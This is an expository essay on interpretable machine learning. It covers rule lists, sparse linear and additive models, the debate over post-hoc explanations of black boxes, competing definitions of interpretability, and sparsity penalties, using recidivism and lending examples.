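# What makes a machine-learning model interpretable: constraints, domain knowledge and human cognitive capacity

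## What an interpretable model is, and how one is trained

Interpretable machine learning deals with predictive models that a person can follow from input to output. Courts and lenders use predictive models to help decide who gets bail or a loan, and the people who act on a prediction or live with its results often want to know how the model arrived at it. Designers of an interpretable model restrict its form so that people can follow it without needing a second model to explain it. People disagree about who must be able to follow the model, and how closely.

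Nearly all the models discussed here are trained by supervised learning, which starts from past cases with known outcomes. Each case has *features*, the input variables, such as a borrower's age or number of late payments, and a *label*, the outcome to predict, such as whether the borrower defaulted. A model is a function from features to a prediction. Its *parameters* are the adjustable parts of that function, such as coefficients or thresholds. Training searches for parameters that give a low *training error*, the average over the past cases of a loss that measures how bad each prediction was. For yes-or-no predictions, the simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the training error is the share of cases the model gets wrong. A model can reach a low training error by fitting quirks of its training cases, so modellers hold back a test set and judge the model on that.

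### Four families of model

A *linear model* multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. If the coefficients are small whole numbers, the model is a points-based score that a doctor can work out on paper. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that screens for sleep apnoea: 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, 2 more for an index of at least 40, and minus 6 for being female. Anyone who scores above 1 screens positive. A 65-year-old with an index of 32 and normal blood pressure scores 6 and screens positive if male, but scores 0 and screens negative if female.

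A *decision tree* is a branching series of conditions with a prediction at the end of each branch. A *rule list* is a one-sided tree written as an ordered list of if-then rules, where the first rule that fits the case gives the prediction. A minimal example is "if more than three prior offences, predict arrest; otherwise predict no arrest".

An *additive model* keeps the sum of the linear model but gives each feature a curve in place of a single coefficient:

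$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the expected outcome, $g$ converts it to a scale on which contributions add up, $\beta_0$ is a starting value, and each $f_j$ is the curve for feature $x_j$. An additive model of diabetes risk might have one curve for blood glucose and one for each other measurement, and a reader can plot and inspect each curve.

A *neural network* passes its inputs through layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to them. A typical example takes the pixels of a chest x-ray and returns a probability of pneumonia. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) points out that diagnostic networks often contain millions of parameters. That is far more than short-term memory can hold, so a doctor who inspected them would not learn why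 one image came out positive.

A model that nobody can follow is usually called a *black box*. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term both for a function too complicated for anyone to comprehend and for one its owner keeps secret. Even a ten-line points score is a black box to a defendant if the vendor won't publish it. Models of the same type can also differ in how easy they are to follow. Rudin notes that standard methods for growing decision trees may use 200 conditions where 5 would have given the same accuracy, and few people would call the larger tree easy to follow.

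### A rule list with three rules

The specimen that the literature returns to most often comes from Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. They trained it on records from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether a person will be arrested again within two years. In paraphrase:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
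2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. In every other case, predict no arrest.

The last line is a default, so people count this as a three-rule list. The list is the entire model, and on the Florida data it is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used in the US justice system.

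Dana, an invented example, is a 22-year-old woman with two prior offences. The first rule doesn't fit her but the second does, so the model predicts an arrest and ignores the rest of the list. A reader can also work out that with one prior offence instead of two, Dana would reach the default and the prediction would flip, as it would if she were 24. A judge can see from the first rule that the model predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, based on age and sex alone, which the judge may find objectionable.

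The judge cannot tell from the list why any of this holds. Angelino and colleagues warn that their models are unfit for making policy because they are predictive, not causal, and do not account for the consequences of true and false positives. For example, the prediction would change on Dana's 24th birthday even if nothing else about Dana did.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

The other way to get an account of a prediction is to train whatever model predicts best and then apply a separate method to it. The result is a *post-hoc explanation*. Three such methods come up constantly. LIME makes slightly altered copies of one case, runs the black box on them, and fits a small linear model to the answers. SHAP divides the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction moves as one feature varies.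 (*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) counts a third line of research beside these two, mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers the internal workings of trained neural networks.)

Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation were simple enough to understand and agreed with the black box on every possible input, it would compute the same function, and one could deploy it instead. So if the black box is still needed, the explanation must disagree with it on at least one input.

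This argument is logically hard to fault, but it doesn't establish how often an explanation will be wrong. Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. It is wrong in one case in ten, and the user can't tell which cases those are. She also objects that even an explanation with high agreement can misdescribe how the model works, because two models can produce the same predictions from different features. In US arrest data, age and criminal history correlate with race, so an explanation that cites race could closely match the outputs of a model that never uses race.

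The first argument, though, applies only to explanations that try to reproduce the whole model, and an explanation of a single prediction doesn't have to. For example, "Rule 2 applied to Dana" leaves out most of the list but is exactly right. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) reports a test on three credit datasets that used explanations as predictors and recorded the false positive rate, meaning how often an explanation gave a positive where the model gave a negative. The rate was zero on all three datasets for explanations taken from the model's own rules, and 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33% for LIME. This supports partial explanations in general but not post-hoc explanation of black boxes, since the exact explanations were available only because the model had readable rules.

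Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations are inexact but deny that this makes them useless, since people also learn from scientific idealisations, which are literally false. They cite an experiment in which explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change when its input changed, and another in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they had a heat map of the image regions that drove its output. They also report contrary results, including one in which explanations sometimes made people more likely to accept automated output without checking it. The experiments so far suggest that explanations sometimes help, but they give little basis for predicting when.

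Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested how inexact explanations are in practice by turning each one back into a predictor. They read off every feature's effect and added the effects up, refitting only an overall level. They then scored the predictors on 13 real datasets by AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The black boxes averaged 0.917, the predictors rebuilt from SHAP 0.895, and those rebuilt from LIME 0.845, which is below a plain linear model at 0.883. Selbæk and Hammer think these results count somewhat against Rudin's position, because a black box with a good explanation keeps its accuracy and conveys nearly everything an additive model would.

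That reading is fair for average information content, but it doesn't answer Rudin's objection about individual cases, where a defendant needs the explanation of one prediction to be right. An additive model fitted directly to the data also scored 0.900, slightly better than any of the rebuilt predictors. A person who can absorb only the additive part of an explanation could have got it from that model, with no doubt about whether it was true.

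### The training objective

If the account is to come from the model itself, the restriction has to enter during training. Rudin and colleagues write the general problem like this:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Loss}(f, z_i) \; + \; C \cdot \text{InterpretabilityPenalty}(f)$$

$$\text{subject to InterpretabilityConstraint}(f)$$

The symbol $f$ stands for a candidate model and $\mathcal{F}$ for the family it comes from, such as all rule lists. Each $z_i$ is one of the $n$ training cases, including its features and label, so the first term is the training error. The *interpretability penalty* is a number that grows as the model gets harder to understand, such as the number of rules. A more complicated model can still be chosen if it is accurate enough to offset its larger penalty. The *interpretability constraint* excludes some models however accurate they are.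 For example, if a points score has to use whole numbers between −10 and 10, a model with a coefficient of 3.7 is excluded. The choice of family is also a constraint.

The constant $C$ sets how much the error must fall to justify added complexity. In the rule-list case, where Rudin's earlier paper writes it as $\lambda$, the loss is the share of people the list misclassifies and the penalty is the number of rules. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule has to cut the training error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. Suppose a hypothetical three-rule list misclassifies 34% of people and a five-rule list 33%. The sum of loss and weighted penalty is 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37 for the short list and 0.33 + 0.05 = 0.38 for the long one, so the short list is better. At $\lambda = 0.001$ the sums are 0.343 and 0.335, so the long list is better.

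Ordinary regularisation also adds a complexity penalty to the loss, to stop a model from fitting noise, and its formula has the same form. The two differ in what the penalty measures and in how $C$ is set. Rudin and colleagues allow $C$ to be set either by cross-validation, which tries several values and keeps the one that predicts held-out cases best, or by the user's own view of how much accuracy to give up for a simpler model. Cross-validation on predictive accuracy doesn't measure whether anybody understands the result. The penalty doesn't measure this directly either, because it has to be something a computer can calculate. It is a *proxy* for understanding, and Rudin and colleagues concede that a model which solves the optimisation problem may still not be interpretable enough to use.

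Solving this problem can be hard because the number of possible rule lists grows exponentially with the number of candidate rules, so checking them one by one is infeasible even for small datasets. CORELS, the algorithm of Angelino and colleagues, discards unfinished lists in bulk. Because the first rule that fits a person decides the prediction, later rules can't undo a mistake made by earlier ones. Suppose an unfinished list of three rules already misclassifies 35% of people. At $\lambda = 0.01$, its objective value will be at least 0.35 + 0.03 = 0.38, whatever rules are added. If the search has already found a better complete list, with a value of 0.37, CORELS can discard the unfinished list and all its continuations. Once every list has been checked or discarded, the best one found is provably optimal for that objective on the training data. According to Rudin, CORELS solved the Florida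 problem in under a minute.

Neural networks can also have constraints of this kind. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with about eight billion parameters, trained by the company Guide Labs. The model has a layer of *concepts*, which are human-named properties, between the body of the network and its output. Each output score splits exactly into contributions from the concepts and a remainder. By the company's own measurements, the part of the prediction that runs through concepts grows with training compute. The remainder is unnamed, so a reader can only partly follow such a model.

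### Why anyone wants this, and when nobody needs it

This effort is worthwhile because a good test score isn't enough. In the *Introduction* to his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Christoph Molnar describes a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background and a whale detector that relied on artefacts in the audio files. Both did well on their test sets because those sets contained the same snow and artefacts.

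Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that people need explanations when the formal statement of the problem is *incomplete*, meaning that something important is missing from the objective and nobody knows how to add it. They distinguish this from uncertainty, such as that in an estimate of a missile's position, which can be quantified and reasoned about in a way that a missing goal can't. A hospital may train a system to control cholesterol and leave out whether patients will take the drugs. A lender may want fair decisions without being able to define fairness in full, and an engineer can't list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Scientists may want to gain knowledge from a model but have no formula for that goal. Even when two goals are well defined, such as privacy and accuracy, they may conflict, and the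 right balance may vary from case to case.

The recidivism list fits the account well. Its objective includes the error rate and the number of rules, but not whether a clean record should count in a young man's favour or how serious the current charge is. Someone who reads the list notices both omissions and can correct for them.

An incomplete problem specification is a reason to want an explanation, but Doshi-Velez and Kim leave open whether that explanation comes from the model itself or from a post-hoc method. The argument for interpretable models also depends on Rudin's claim that an unfaithful explanation may hide the gap in the specification that the reader is looking for.

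Some systems need neither. Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt those whose mistakes have no serious consequences, and those studied and tested in real use for long enough that people trust them despite their imperfections. Their examples are ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Rudin and colleagues also exempt low-stakes decisions such as advertising, and add tasks where a person can check or correct the output afterwards, such as tracing the chambers of the heart on a scan. They disagree with Doshi-Velez and Kim about whether reliability is enough. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept a long record of safe operation in the case of aircraft. Rudin and colleagues want an interpretable vision system in a self-driving car even if the car is very reliable, because after a crash somebody will have to find out what it got wrong.

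## Deciding who must understand the model, and what counts as understanding

A lender that wants an interpretable model still has to say what would count as one. Suppose its analysts have trained four models to predict default:

- a linear model with 5 features, which has 6 parameters (a coefficient for each feature and a starting value)
- a linear model with 500 features, which has 501 parameters
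- a decision tree 20 levels deep, which can have up to 1,048,576 endpoints
- a small neural network with 22 parameters, which takes the same 5 features as the small linear model, computes 3 intermediate values from them (its *hidden units*) and combines those into a prediction

Researchers have proposed several definitions of interpretability, and some of them reverse parts of the ranking many people would give, which puts the linear models first, the tree next and the network last.

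### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complains that papers call models interpretable without defining the term. He thinks it covers several different ideas. One is transparency, which means that a person knows how the model works, and he divides this into three kinds.

*Simulatability* is a person's ability to work out a model's output for a given input. In Lipton's strict version, a person could work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, though human capacity is so limited that people's estimates of a reasonable time can differ by only a few orders of magnitude. The 5-feature model meets this standard, but the 500-feature model takes 500 multiplications, which a patient person could do on paper but could never hold in mind at once.

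Trees complicate this, because a tree can grow much faster than the path any one case takes through it. Lipton therefore suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and one on the work behind a single prediction. Nobody could take in a whole tree with a million endpoints, but if each borrower's path passes through at most 20 conditions, a loan officer could check one refusal in a minute or two. The small network also needs little work per prediction, with 15 multiplications to reach the hidden units and 3 more to reach the output. Lipton concludes that no family of models is interpretable by nature, and that a huge linear model, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

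A model is *decomposable* if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations has a meaning of its own. A condition in a decision tree might be "diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a coefficient in a linear model measures how strongly a feature is associated with the outcome. Size doesn't matter, so the 500-feature model passes if all its features mean something to the reader. It fails if they are anonymous or heavily engineered, as a weighted blend of 40 account statistics would be. The small network fails because nobody can say what its second hidden unit stands for.

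Lipton warns that a coefficient can seem intuitive and still mislead. In his example of a model that predicts flu risk, the association between risk and vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. This is probably because people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated, so vaccination partly stands in for risk when the model has no other measure of it.

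*Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes a lawsuit over race in Harvard's admissions. Harvard's research office had fitted a logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, and found a coefficient of −0.418 for Asian applicants who were not from low-income families, which suggested that being Asian went with a lower chance of admission. When Harvard's expert later accounted for certain other variables, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Anyone could say in plain words what the disputed coefficient measured, but that didn't settle the argument. Murdoch and colleagues think the analyses on both sides were flawed, because coefficients like these show association at best, not causation.

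*Algorithmic transparency* means understanding how the training procedure arrives at the model. Lipton points out that for linear models, people understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution. The proof requires enough data, because with 500 features and only 400 borrowers, many sets of coefficients would fit equally well. For deep networks, nobody can guarantee in advance that training will work on a new problem. The certificate of optimality that CORELS gives for a rule list is also a form of algorithmic transparency.

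A guarantee about the training procedure matters most to an engineer whose system retrains itself on new data without human oversight. It does little for a loan officer, because even a model proven to be the best possible could be far too large to read. Lipton adds that human decision-makers have none of the three kinds of transparency. People can give reasons, but the process that produces those reasons may be separate from the one that produced the decision.

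### Accounts that depend on an audience or a field

Lipton's terms mostly describe the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability by its effect, as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Under this definition, we can't judge whether a model is interpretable until we specify who must understand it. The definition also allows post-hoc explanations, which Rudin would not count, so the small network could qualify if someone found a good way to explain its predictions.

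Murdoch and colleagues define interpretable machine learning as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in the data. Knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. A doctor diagnosing one patient needs different information from an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race. They write that in genomics, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model, but these interpretations should be consistent with one another.

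Murdoch et al. (2019) judge an interpretation by three criteria: *predictive accuracy*, or how well the model fits the real relationships in the data; *descriptive accuracy*, or how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned; and *relevancy* to the audience. A simple model does well on descriptive accuracy because a reader can see what it has learned, but it can still fail on the other two. For example, a refused applicant may follow a 5-feature loan model perfectly and get nothing useful from it if the features are ones she can't change, such as age and length of credit history. And if the model predicts badly, a person who follows every step of it has still learned little about who repays loans.

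Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues treat interpretability as a latent property, which researchers can't observe directly and must define through users' behaviour.

Rudin holds that interpretability is domain-specific, so there can be no all-purpose definition. An interpretable model is usually one whose form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or obeys structural knowledge of the domain. For tables of meaningful features, the usual form of loan data, Rudin and colleagues normally count sparsity as part of the definition.

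### The verdicts on the four models

None of these researchers judged the lender's four models, so the verdicts below are inferences from their definitions, on the assumption that every feature has a plain meaning. Relevance depends on the audience, so the last row is for a refused applicant who wants to know what she could change to get the loan.

| Standard | Linear, 5 features | Linear, 500 features | Tree, depth 20 | Small neural network |
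|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability, whole model | Yes | No | No, if the tree is anywhere near full | On paper, with effort |
| Simulatability, one prediction | Yes | Slowly: 500 multiplications | Yes: at most 20 conditions | Yes: 18 multiplications |
| Decomposability | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Algorithmic transparency | Yes | Yes, with enough data | In part | No |
| Presentable in understandable terms | Yes | In part, by listing the largest coefficients | One decision at a time | Only with a post-hoc explanation |
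| Constraints suited to lending | Yes, if lenders accept the features | No: not sparse | No: not sparse | No |
| Relevant knowledge for a refused applicant | Yes, if she can change the features | Yes, if she can change some of them | In part | By trial and error |

The 5-feature model passes every row, with some conditions, so a lender who gets good enough predictions from it doesn't need to choose a definition. The choice matters when that model predicts badly and the lender has to use one of the other three.

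Whether the 500-feature linear model or the tree is easier to understand depends on the task. A loan officer checking one refusal will prefer the tree, because 20 conditions are quicker to go through than 500 products. The applicant may do better with the linear model. Suppose she is 3 points over the cut-off for refusal, and each late payment adds 1.5 points. She needs only her total and that one coefficient, not the other 499, to work out that two fewer late payments would bring her down to the cut-off. In the tree, changing her answer to one condition sends her down a different branch with up to 19 further conditions, and she would have to follow it to the end to find out whether the change helps.

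Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, explains why the two models behave so differently. People understand a linear model through the form of its equation, and can tell from its behaviour at one point how it behaves everywhere. They understand a tree by seeing how it divides up the cases, but its behaviour in one region gives no information about another. Räz calls these two paradigms of interpretability. He looked for mathematical properties that both kinds of model share, but small trees are in general not linear, smooth, continuous or monotone. The only functions in both families are constants, which give everyone the same prediction.

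Räz suggests that interpretability comes in degrees and varies along four dimensions: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how curved or jagged its response to a single input can be, and how much the effect of one input depends on the values of the others. The 500-feature model does badly on the first two and as well as possible on the last two, while the small network does the reverse. Räz sees no consistent way to combine these dimensions into a single score, which explains why the rows of the table conflict.

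The tree is rated "in part" for algorithmic transparency because the usual training method is easy to describe but can produce a different tree after small changes in the training data, as Räz notes. The method picks the split that reduces the error most, repeats this inside each resulting group, and then prunes the tree back.

### Whether linear models are more interpretable than deep networks

Lipton uses his distinctions to dispute the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks. He grants that linear models have more algorithmic transparency, but they lose simulatability when they have enough features, and decomposability when those features are heavily engineered. He thinks the loss of decomposability is common because linear models often need engineered features to predict as well as deep networks, which can use raw or lightly processed ones. In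 his own work on clinical records, linear models could approach the accuracy of recurrent neural networks (networks that process a sequence step by step) only by giving up decomposability. To reach a given accuracy, a modeller may therefore have to choose between a training procedure that people understand and inputs that they understand.

This shows that linear models aren't more interpretable in every case, which is all that Lipton claims. It doesn't show that deep networks are decomposable, because his definition covers every input, parameter and calculation, and a deep network that works on raw data has meaningful inputs but millions of parameters with no meaning that anyone can state. The comparison also depends on what the modeller holds fixed. The small network and the small linear model use the same 5 features, and the linear model does at least as well in every row. Lipton's point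 matters when the linear model needs hundreds of engineered features to match the network's accuracy.

Räz replies that too many inputs make any model harder to understand, not just linear ones. He accepts that coefficients depend on which features the modeller includes, but he separates understanding *of* a model, meaning what it predicts for which inputs, from understanding the world *with* a model. He would say the flu example belongs to the second kind. A reader can know exactly how vaccination changes the flu model's output and still be wrong about what vaccination does.

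The distinction is useful, but it is harder to apply to engineered features than Räz suggests. If a loan model gives a coefficient of 0.8 to a blend of 40 account statistics, a loan officer can't say how a customer could change that input. The officer therefore doesn't fully understand what the model does, whether or not it is right about the world.

### What "domain-specific" claims

One of the two claims in Rudin's thesis would be hard to dispute: the constraints that help people understand a model differ from field to field. Rudin and colleagues ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. Presumably nobody would, although a loan model that used only a few features would usually be considered easier to follow.

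The other claim, that no single definition can cover all fields, doesn't follow. A definition can be the same everywhere even if the means of meeting it vary. "Safe" can mean the same thing for bridges and medicines, although engineers and pharmacologists test for it differently. Similarly, Rudin and colleagues' own first principle requires an interpretable model to obey domain-specific constraints so that humans can more easily understand the model, its predictions or the data. That purpose stays the same when the constraints vary, and it is close to the definition that Doshi-Velez and Kim give.

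The statistician Andrew Gelman asked Rudin whether she should separate "simpler" from "interpretable". In political polling, he said, a model that adjusts for more factors, such as respondents' education, can be easier to interpret and explain than one that doesn't. He also saw no advantage in being able to write such a model on an index card.

An invented example illustrates what he had in mind. Suppose graduates make up 40% of the electorate but 60% of the people who answer a poll, and a candidate has the support of 60% of graduates and 40% of everyone else. The raw average puts the candidate at 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52%. Weighting the two groups by their real share of the electorate gives 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 48%. The raw average is simpler, but a pollster who published it would have to explain why it ignores a known bias that changes who is ahead. The weighted figure takes an extra step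 to calculate, but that step corrects a bias that an informed reader would ask about.

Rudin agreed. She replied that her definition depends entirely on the domain and that she counts a wide range of models as interpretable, including some neural networks for computer vision. She concentrates on sparse models because she finds them useful for problems in medicine, criminal justice and energy reliability.

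Gelman's example is good evidence that interpretability is not the same as simplicity, a point Rudin and colleagues also make. It is weaker evidence that interpretability is domain-specific, because its two cases involve different questions, and either question could come up in polling or lending. The pollster's reader wants to know why the estimate should be believed, while the loan officer wants to know how the model reached its output. In Räz's terms, adjusting for education makes the model itself slightly harder to understand but makes it easier to use the model to understand the electorate.

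Some physicists avoid the problem by using two words. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) define *interpretability* as a property of a model's structure, independent of data and domain knowledge. Newton's law of gravity, they say, would be equally interpretable if the gravitational constant had a different value. They use *explainability* for the ability to connect a model to what a field already knows. (Other writers often use the word for post-hoc explanation, which is different.) Cosmologists, for example, describe the density of dark matter around galaxies with simple formulas whose parameters they understand, but they can't say why the formulas have the shape they do. Such formulas are interpretable but not fully explainable. In these terms, Gelman's adjustment makes the poll more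 explainable and either leaves its interpretability unchanged or slightly lowers it.

The disagreement with Rudin is therefore partly about words, since both sides think that fit with domain knowledge matters, but it still affects how people can check a claim that a model is interpretable. If a model counts as interpretable whenever experts in the field find it helpful, a vendor can always find a sense in which its product qualifies. Rudin and colleagues partly answer this by comparing interpretability to predictive performance. Modellers choose among many performance measures to suit the problem, and nobody concludes that performance is undefined. But each of those measures has an exact formula, and modellers normally state which one they used. Similarly, Lipton writes that any claim about interpretability should fix a specific definition.

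### Whether a project needs the notion at all

A team could also decide to stop using the word "interpretability". Räz reports that Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), argues that the notion lacks a clear meaning and questions whether interpretability is an important problem in its own right. Grote takes a related view of medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*, arguing that an opaque model is a problem insofar as its opacity may make it harder to ensure that the model works beyond its training data or to get the best decisions from clinicians and machines together.

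Räz answers the charge of unclarity with a comparison to mathematics. Different theorems need different methods of proof, yet mathematicians can tell whether a given proof is acceptable and why. Similarly, people come to understand linear models and trees in different ways, but in each case we can state what they understand. The comparison seems right for the models he examines, which people have studied for decades. It is less reassuring for deep networks, where he admits that the methods are mostly still missing.

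Krishnan's doubt about importance is harder to dismiss, because a team with a definite purpose can often pursue it directly. A hospital unsure whether a model will work on its own patients can test it on them, and it won't learn more from any definition of interpretability than from that test. Räz's best reply is that people can't challenge predictions that affect them unless they know what those predictions are and how the model behaves. The earlier argument from incomplete objectives also applies, since a team can't test directly for a goal it hasn't managed to state. The doubt is still useful at the start of a project, because to answer it the team must name its purpose and ask whether a simpler check would serve it.

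### Questions to settle before training

If the purpose passes that check, the team has to decide who will use the model, for what task, with how much time, and whether they need to understand the whole model or single decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim list factors like these and hypothesize that applications that share them need similar explanations. They propose testing this with experiments, so a team should treat the factors as a checklist and not as established findings.

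The size of model that suits a user depends partly on their background. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know over a smaller, more opaque one. A hospital ethicist may care less about those facts and more about whether the decisions are ethical. If several groups will use a model, the team should list them all, because a model that suits clinicians may be useless to the ethicist.

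The task should be something the user will do with what they learn, such as catching data errors or telling a customer why the lender turned her down. Gambhir and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what action would follow from an interpretation, partly to guard against confirmation bias. If none would, they advise the modeller to reconsider whether interpretability is necessary. A lender, for example, might plan to retrain the model without any feature whose effect the compliance team can't justify.

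Time limits can rule out a model that its users could otherwise understand. Someone treating a patient or running an industrial plant has to understand the model quickly, while a scientist or a discrimination investigator may be willing to spend hours on it. The 500-feature model might be acceptable to an investigator with a week to go through the coefficients, but not to a nurse at the bedside.

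Whether people need to understand the whole model depends largely on the task. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect that scientific understanding and detecting bias require knowledge of general patterns, while justifying a decision requires only the reasons for that decision. The depth-20 tree could serve a loan officer who has to justify refusals one at a time, but not an auditor checking whether the lender treats any group unfairly, because the unfair rule could be on any of a million branches.

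The first answers may be wrong. Rudin and colleagues warn that the right definition might not be clear at the start, and that a team may need several rounds with domain experts to refine it. Writing the answers down before training still helps, because a team that waits can pick whichever definition its finished model happens to meet. The lender might write that a loan officer, given a printout of the model and two minutes, should be able to name the conditions behind any refusal. The depth-20 tree would probably meet that standard, and the lender could check by running a trial with a few loan officers.

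## Sparsity: limiting how many parts the model has

A loan officer who has two minutes to read a model's printout will manage best if it is short. When the data is a table of meaningful features, modellers therefore usually start with *sparsity*, which means giving the model few parts. They must decide which parts to count and then find a training method that keeps the count low.

### What to count

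There are several ways to count a model's parts. The three-rule list from Florida uses three features: age, sex and number of prior offences. Its rules contain five conditions, two in each of the first two rules and one in the third. A reader working out Dana's prediction needs at most four of them, because the second rule applies to her. In a linear model the natural count is the number of non-zero coefficients, and in a tree it is the number of *leaves*, the endpoints that give a prediction. In models that add up the outputs of many rules, the number of rules active for one case also matters.

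Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, applies the same counts to models of different types. These are averages over 12 datasets, most of them medical:

| Method | Conditions in the whole model | Conditions per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| RPTE | 72 | 30.0 |
| RuleFit | 78 | 78.1 |
| EBM | 13,597 | 28.7 |
| XGBoost | 1,773 | 279.2 |

RPTE is Krishnamoorthy's own method, which adds up the outputs of a few small trees. RuleFit extracts rules from a collection of trees and gives each rule a weight. An EBM, or explainable boosting machine, is an additive model that stores each curve as a table of steps, and here each step counts as a condition. XGBoost adds up the outputs of hundreds of trees, and most people treat the model as a black box.

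The EBM has by far the largest total but the smallest count per prediction, because a reader looks up only one step on each curve. An auditor who must check every entry would prefer RPTE, but a loan officer explaining one refusal would find the two about equal.

### Short forms and typing errors

A small model suits people because they can hold only a limited number of items in mind. Rudin and colleagues add that it is easier to troubleshoot and to check for typing errors. COMPAS, the proprietary risk score, may need more than 130 inputs. If a clerk gets each entry wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). For a form with the three items in the Florida list, the chance is about 3%.

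*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) goes further, claiming that a 1% error rate on 100 or more questions could put several wrong entries on almost everyone's form. This is an overstatement, since only about 37% of 130-item forms would have two or more errors. An error also matters only if it changes the score. One wrong answer among 130 may barely change it, while a miscounted prior offence can reverse the prediction of a three-rule list. The paper also notes that typing errors had serious consequences in California, where the scoring system was very simple.

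A better argument for a short model is that the person it scores can find an error and show how it affected the result. The paper describes Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole after his COMPAS score was calculated with a wrong entry. He couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the entry had affected his score. If the model had been a published list of three rules, he could have reapplied them with the correct entry in under a minute.

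### Charging for each part

The most direct way to limit the number of parts is to charge for each one in the training objective, as CORELS does. Suppose an analyst has three rule lists and adds a fixed penalty per rule to the error of each:

| Rules | Error | Total at 0.005 per rule | Total at 0.001 per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.310 | **0.325** | 0.313 |
| 8 | 0.300 | 0.340 | **0.308** |
| 20 | 0.297 | 0.397 | 0.317 |

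The higher penalty selects the 3-rule list and the lower one selects the 8-rule list. Going from 3 rules to 8 cuts the error by 0.010, or 0.002 per extra rule, so the 3-rule list scores best at any penalty above 0.002. Going from 8 to 20 cuts it by only 0.00025 per extra rule, so the 20-rule list scores best only when the penalty is below 0.00025. The analyst doesn't need to set the penalty exactly, because any value between 0.00025 and 0.002 selects the same 8-rule list.

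Ustun and Rudin (2014), in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, point out that a user can choose this penalty before training. With 10,000 past cases, a penalty of 0.002 means accepting up to 20 more mistakes for each rule removed. A user who finds this unnatural can instead set a hard cap, such as "at most 8 rules", which guarantees a maximum size no matter how much accuracy is lost.

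The same approach works for other models. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) uses an objective that penalizes each leaf and limits the depth of the tree. For linear models, the penalty is usually on the number of non-zero coefficients and is called the *L0 penalty*. Ustun and Rudin minimize a combination of this penalty and the error rate. If a computer solves that problem exactly, the model gives up accuracy only to become sparser and loses none through approximation.

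Solving the problem exactly is hard because the penalty depends on the number of nonzero coefficients, which changes in jumps. A coefficient of 0.001 adds as much to the penalty as a coefficient of 5, and only a coefficient of exactly zero adds nothing. Methods that improve a model through many small adjustments therefore can't use the penalty to tell which way to adjust a coefficient. The computer has to choose which features to keep, and 30 features allow more than a billion combinations.

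### The L1 penalty

The usual shortcut is the *L1 penalty*, which adds up the absolute sizes of the coefficients instead of counting them. With the usual smooth loss functions, standard software can then train the model quickly, and many coefficients are set to exactly zero. The solution can be guaranteed to be the best for the L1 objective, but that objective is only a proxy for the count. For example, a model with three coefficients of 1 has a penalty of 3, which is lower than the penalty of 5 for a model with a single coefficient of 5, even though it has more parts.

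The L1 penalty also distorts the coefficients that remain. Suppose two uncorrelated features, measured on the same scale, would have coefficients of 5 and 2 without a penalty. In the simplest case, with squared error as the loss, the L1 penalty shrinks both by the same amount. A penalty just strong enough to reduce the 2 to zero also reduces the 5 to 3. An L0 penalty could remove the weaker feature and leave the other coefficient at 5.

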